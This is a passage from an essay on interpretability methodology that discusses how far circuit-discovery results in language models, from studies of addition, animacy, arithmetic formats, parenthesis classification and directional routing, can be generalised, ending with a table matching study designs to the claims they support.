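With α at 0.4, all 64 groups form a single family. At 0.6 there are about five families, including one for numbers of equal length and one for sums in which the first number is longer. As α approaches 1, every group becomes its own family. The same data could therefore support a claim that the model has one addition circuit or five. Sun also plotted the circuits on a map that places similar ones close together without using a threshold, and the five families were well separated there too. But 80% of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79, so a small change in α within that range can change the count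 considerably.

A researcher can justify a threshold in advance by repeating the circuit search on a second sample of prompts from the same group. If two circuits for the same kind of sum correlate at only 0.7, a correlation of 0.6 between circuits for different kinds of sum is weak evidence of a difference. Rai and colleagues used the same reasoning to set noise thresholds from resampled prompts.

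The criterion also has to match the claim. Sun acknowledges that comparing edge scores treats two circuits as different even if they carry out the same procedure with different parts. Such a comparison therefore can't test a claim about function, the axis Trott considers essential.

### Choosing conditions that could break the claim

Suppose we claim that models produce an answer using heads that copy it to the last position. A task whose answer isn't in the prompt, such as recalling a country's capital, would test this claim better than another task about choosing a name.

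Varying one condition at a time isn't enough. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish people from things. A model should favour nouns for people after "The victim was examined by the" and nouns for things after "The victim was blinded by the". They compared the average logits of 400 to 450 nouns of each kind. In each of four models, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with at least 85% faithfulness.

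They then tested these circuits with sentences from another dataset, with named entities as answers instead of common nouns, and with both changes at once. The table gives each circuit's accuracy, with the full model's in brackets.

| Model | New sentences | New answers | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
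| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

Most of the circuits still worked with one change, but all four did much worse than the full model with both. If the two changes did independent damage in GPT-2 small, its circuit should have scored about 0.95 × 0.69 = 66% with both, but it scored 5%. Qwen is an exception because its circuit did worst on new sentences alone. That circuit contains only 1.74% of the model's edges, compared with 7% to 13% in the other models, which may make it more sensitive to wording.

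Accuracy is the safer measure here because Punzo and colleagues report identical faithfulness scores for the new sentences and for both changes, even though the accuracies differ greatly.

The researchers found new circuits for the named entities, which scored 92% to 96% on those entities and had an overlap of about 0.4 to 0.7 with the original circuits. A full grid would also run these new circuits on the common nouns to test whether transfer works both ways, which it often didn't for variants of entity binding.

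The study includes good controls for chance. Random circuits of the same size were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness below 0.1, while ablating other sets of 20 edges reduced it much less. A circuit from another task would have been a stricter control.

"Repeating over seeds" can mean resampling the prompts used for discovery or retraining the model. Punzo and colleagues used three random seeds to choose the discovery prompts, and the resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0. This is good evidence that the search is stable on one trained model. Testing whether a retrained model would have the same circuit requires different training seeds. A second discovery method is also necessary, because EAP-IG could repeatedly produce the same error.

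The choice of prompts also limits the claim. The researchers kept only the prompt pairs that a model completed as intended, 45% to 50% of the 9,532 pairs. Their circuits therefore describe how the models succeed at this task and may not describe what happens when they fail.

### Prediction as the strongest test

The strongest test of a general claim is to predict the results for a new type of circuit before seeing them, because a researcher who has seen the results can usually find a wording that fits them. Several studies have tried to predict behaviour from circuits, although they differ in how much the researchers had already seen when they made their predictions.

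Sun used the differences between addition circuits to explain differences in accuracy. Gemma-2-2B uses different circuits for a + b and b + a when one number is longer than the other, whereas a model that treated the two orders alike would not need separate circuits. Its accuracy also differs between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20%, and is generally higher when the longer number comes first. However, the two circuit families separate only as the threshold α rises from 0.5 to 0.53, so a slightly lower threshold would have hidden the difference.

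Different circuits are not always a bad sign. In another model, phi-1.5, Sun compared logical expressions with and without parentheses. Parentheses don't change the answer when the only operator is "not", yet the circuits differed and adding parentheses reduced accuracy by 40%. The circuits also differed for expressions that contain "and" as well, where parentheses can change the answer, but accuracy was stable. A researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which inputs the model should treat alike. Sun traced circuits and measured accuracy on the same groups of problems, so these results come closer to explaining accuracy than to predicting it.

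de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 arithmetic problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model solved 87.4% of them in digits but far fewer in words.

For each model and format, the researchers took the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores as the circuit. They based the scores on the model's own answers, so the method needs no answer key. They also measured each problem's loading, the sum of its attribution scores on the neurons in the digit circuit.

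| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with digit circuit | Correlation of overlap and accuracy across models | Models in which loading predicts correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 12 of 13 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 11 of 13 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 9 of 13 |

The overlaps are small but well above the 0.005 expected for two random sets of this size. Overlap predicts which formats are hardest, which models handle a format best, and which problems a model solves.

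The comparison between formats is the weakest evidence, since there are only three formats to rank. English is probably also the most common of the three languages in the training data, which could increase both accuracy and overlap. The comparison between models is better, but the 13 models include four sizes of Qwen 3, so they are not fully independent. The comparison between problems is the most convincing because the model and the format stay fixed.

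At that level, models almost always get problems wrong when the loading on the digit circuit is low. They are more likely to get problems right when the loading is high, but still often fail. Using the circuit therefore seems close to necessary for a correct answer, but not sufficient. However, correct answers are rare, which makes failure easier to predict. For the median model in Italian, always predicting failure would be right 93% of the time.

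A simpler measure often predicts better. In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. In English, loading accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness and entropy for 11.9%. The figures were 5.3% and 20.4% in Spanish, and 6.0% and 11.1% in Italian. Loading still added information in all three languages, and it did at least as well as two probes trained to predict correctness from the model's activations.

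De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the method works, and that identifying shared neurons doesn't show what those neurons compute. The circuits contain no attention heads, so the study tests how well shared processing predicts accuracy but doesn't test shared routing.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, predicted how models would behave on inputs they had not received. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also properly nested, so a model could learn either to count the parentheses or to check the nesting. The string "())(" distinguishes the two rules because it has two of each parenthesis, but its third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened.

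The researchers looked for heads whose attention distinguished the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened. They searched using only strings on which both rules agree, then predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule on the new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule. The test identified 68% of the models that followed the rule.

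Many two-layer models learned the nesting rule anyway, which makes a high success rate easier to achieve. But Li and colleagues found the relationship in two-layer and three-layer models separately, and adding the attention patterns improved on predictions made from the training settings alone. They also tested 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Of the models with a similar head, 76% followed the grammatical rule on new sentences, and the test identified 85% of all the models that followed it.

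Li and colleagues replaced the attention in the parenthesis models with uniform attention. Models with the most common kind of predictive head then followed the nesting rule more often, so those heads had been working against the rule. A rarer kind supported the rule, as expected. An attention pattern can therefore reliably predict a model's behaviour without helping to produce it.

This limits what a correct prediction can establish. Li and colleagues want to predict behaviour, and a reliable sign is enough for that. A claim about how circuits route information is also about what the components do. To test it, a researcher should predict the effect of an intervention in a circuit type that was not used to form the claim. For example, someone who has studied five circuit types might predict that ablating the corresponding heads in three others will at least halve the logit difference. The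 number defines in advance what would count as a failed prediction. None of the three prediction studies held out circuit types in this way.

### Disclosing the assumptions

Predicting the effect of an ablation also depends on assumptions about what the ablation does. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make causal claims should state such assumptions. For activation patching, they list three: that the circuit includes every pathway that matters, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. A large patching effect doesn't confirm these assumptions, because the effect could travel through a dormant or parallel route.

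Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers that use four kinds of method. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating what else had to be true, and three did so in part. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section. Either 19 or 26 of those papers relied on a score in this way, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the coders.

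The larger audit used only abstracts and publication details, which can't show what sections a paper has. The finding about missing sections therefore depends mainly on the ten papers, which one person coded. The coding also seems harsh in one case. Lin and Liu record no test that could have falsified the assumptions in Wang and colleagues' study of the name circuit. But Wang and colleagues searched for evidence that their circuit was incomplete, found large gaps and reported them. They tested one of the assumptions without labelling it as an assumption, which is still a reason to ask for clearer disclosure.

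Lin and Liu propose five requirements. Authors should state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, and name the strategy that supports it. They should list their assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each. For every core assumption, they should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a description of what would count against it. They should also explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

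Meeting Lin and Liu's minimum requirements takes little work, though they don't estimate how much. They provide templates that authors can copy, and authors can describe what would count against an assumption without running a new experiment. This also makes it easy to comply without much thought, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. They want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist. They respond to the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science by saying that authors who describe their results without causal language can avoid the requirements.

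A claim about a family of circuits also assumes that the circuits studied are representative of the rest. Testing this assumption takes much more work than disclosing it. Eight circuit types, two discovery methods and five trained copies of a model require 80 searches, and running each resulting circuit on all eight sets of prompts takes 640 evaluations. This is feasible for small models, but few researchers can afford to train a large model five times. Those who can't should not extend the claim to new training runs.

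### A worked example

Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, states the limits of the study openly but also draws some broader conclusions, which makes it a useful example. Taylor added a component called a router to each layer of a transformer. Every attention head has four learned directions, and the router determines how much of each direction to remove from the head's output:

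o′ = o − Σ rₖ (o · dₖ) dₖ

Here o is the head's output, dₖ is a direction of length 1, and rₖ is a weight between 0 (keep the part of o along dₖ) and 1 (remove it). The weights depend on the residual stream averaged over all token positions. Directional routing therefore mainly filters what heads write, but the averaging also gives information a second way to travel between positions, which a standard transformer doesn't have.

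In a model with 433 million parameters, setting all the weights to zero reduced accuracy on an induction task from 93.4% to zero. Ablating three induction heads reduced it only to 92.5%. On eight factual prompts, such as "The capital of France is", turning off routing reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero, while ablating the main head for the task hardly changed it on average. Taylor concludes in the abstract that routing is the model's "dominant computational pathway" and that the heads it coordinates are replaceable.

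Turning off routing changes the output of all 144 heads, while the head ablations remove at most a few. Ablating a set of control heads reduced induction accuracy to 86.6%, a larger drop than ablating the induction heads caused. Other heads may have compensated for the ablated induction heads, or the search may have missed the heads that matter most.

The damage is also probably not specific to these two tasks. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 15.0 with the learned routing and at best 3,575 when Taylor used the same fixed weight for every direction. A model that predicts ordinary text this badly will probably fail at most tasks.

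For the prompt about France, a fixed weight of 0.5 gave "Paris" a logit of 4.10, close to the 4.73 with learned routing and far above the −6.21 with routing off. So a high logit for "Paris" seems to require some suppression, but the router doesn't seem to need to adjust that suppression to the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that coordination is what matters. The normal probability of "Paris" was only about 0.1%, so the test measures a small preference, not successful recall.

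As written, the router's averaging formula includes later positions. If Taylor trained the model this way, the router could have passed on information about the tokens the model was supposed to predict. This would help explain why routing reduced perplexity by 31% to 56% without improving multiple-choice results, and why it helped most at the beginning of a text. Taylor instead argues that routing sharpened predictions without adding knowledge, and that it helped less later in a text because averaging loses information.

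Taylor says that the circuit analysis covers only factual recall and induction, and that each model comes from a single training run. Taylor used a second model, with 26 million parameters, only to test perplexity and the design, so the circuit evidence comes from one network. Even if the two circuit types were a random sample, they would give a lower bound of only 22%. The results support a sentence such as "In one 433-million-parameter model with directional routing, turning off all routing eliminated induction and suppressed the right answers to eight factual prompts."

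A broader claim might be that most circuits in models with directional routing depend more on routing than on any single head. To test it, a researcher could train five copies of the model and add the name task and subject–verb agreement. Turning off routing for one head at a time would make the ablations more comparable in size. The researcher could also predict the results for arithmetic before running that test. Even many such experiments would not support a claim about standard transformers, which don't have directional routing. Taylor leaves open whether they have an equivalent.

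### Tracing routes in ordinary text

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, examined far more behaviours but tested each one less directly. They traced routes for individual predictions in ordinary text, without choosing a task or writing corrupted prompts. Their method starts from the final residual stream at one position and works backwards. At each point, a vector z that contributes to a sum y gets the score

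proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector's importance is its share of the total proximity. The method keeps every connection above a threshold and repeats the calculation for the positions it leads to. This takes one run of the model. For 50 name-task prompts, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

Ferrando and Voita studied Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences of web text, as well as on code, other languages and arithmetic. Previous-token heads, and heads that join the pieces of a word, were among the most important in their layers across the web text. Other heads were specialised. For example, the most important heads for addition were among the least important for web text. They also found that at the first full stop in a text, almost no component outside the first and last few layers adds anything to the residual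 stream. Researchers who started from a chosen task would have had little reason to look there.

Sampling predictions from text partly makes up for the lack of a list of a model's behaviours, and it reduces the bias towards tasks that are easy to trace. But a component can contribute a large vector that has no effect on the answer, or a small one that determines it. Like RelP, the method treats attention weights as fixed, so it can miss heads that change where later heads attend. The results therefore support a broad claim about which heads contribute to one model's predictions, but not about which heads are necessary for them.

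Patching has its own weakness, because its results depend on the corrupted prompts. Ferrando and Voita found a similar dependence when they compared the original prompts for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small with two alternatives. The important heads hardly changed when the first year ended in 01, but they became less important when it ended in 00. They used their own importance scores rather than patching, but their finding is still a good reason to choose the corrupted prompts before seeing the results. Route tracing and patching also work well together. A researcher could trace routes for a large random sample of predictions, then patch or ablate the components in a random subset.

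### From the test to the sentence

The next table matches common designs with the broadest sentence that each supports if the result is positive.

| What the researcher tested | Broadest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| One circuit in one model, on one set of templates | "On sentences from these templates, this model can do the task with these components." |
| The same circuit on a grid of new sentences and answers | "The circuit also works under these conditions, but fails under these." |
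| Ablations for two circuit types in one model, as in Taylor's study | "In this model, these two behaviours depend on this component." |
| Attribution on a random sample of text in one model, as in Ferrando and Voita's study | "In this model, these heads contribute heavily to predictions on this kind of text." |
| One circuit type in many training runs | "Networks of this design, trained in this way, usually form this mechanism." |
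| One circuit type in several model families | "The mechanism occurs in these models," with their names and number. |
| Several circuit types and families, with correct predictions for interventions on held-out cases | "Models of this kind generally use this mechanism for behaviours of this kind." |

None of these designs supports the unqualified claim "Transformers route information this way." Claims that use "usually" or "generally" also need numbers. De Varda and colleagues, for example, report a result for Italian "in 9 of 13 models", so readers can see how often it failed as well as how often it held. The count should include models that couldn't do the task and searches that found no faithful circuit.

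When a claim fails a test, a researcher can reasonably narrow the family of circuits it covers. For instance, if a claim about copying holds for names but fails for numbers, the new claim might cover only names. The narrower claim then needs to be tested on new circuits.
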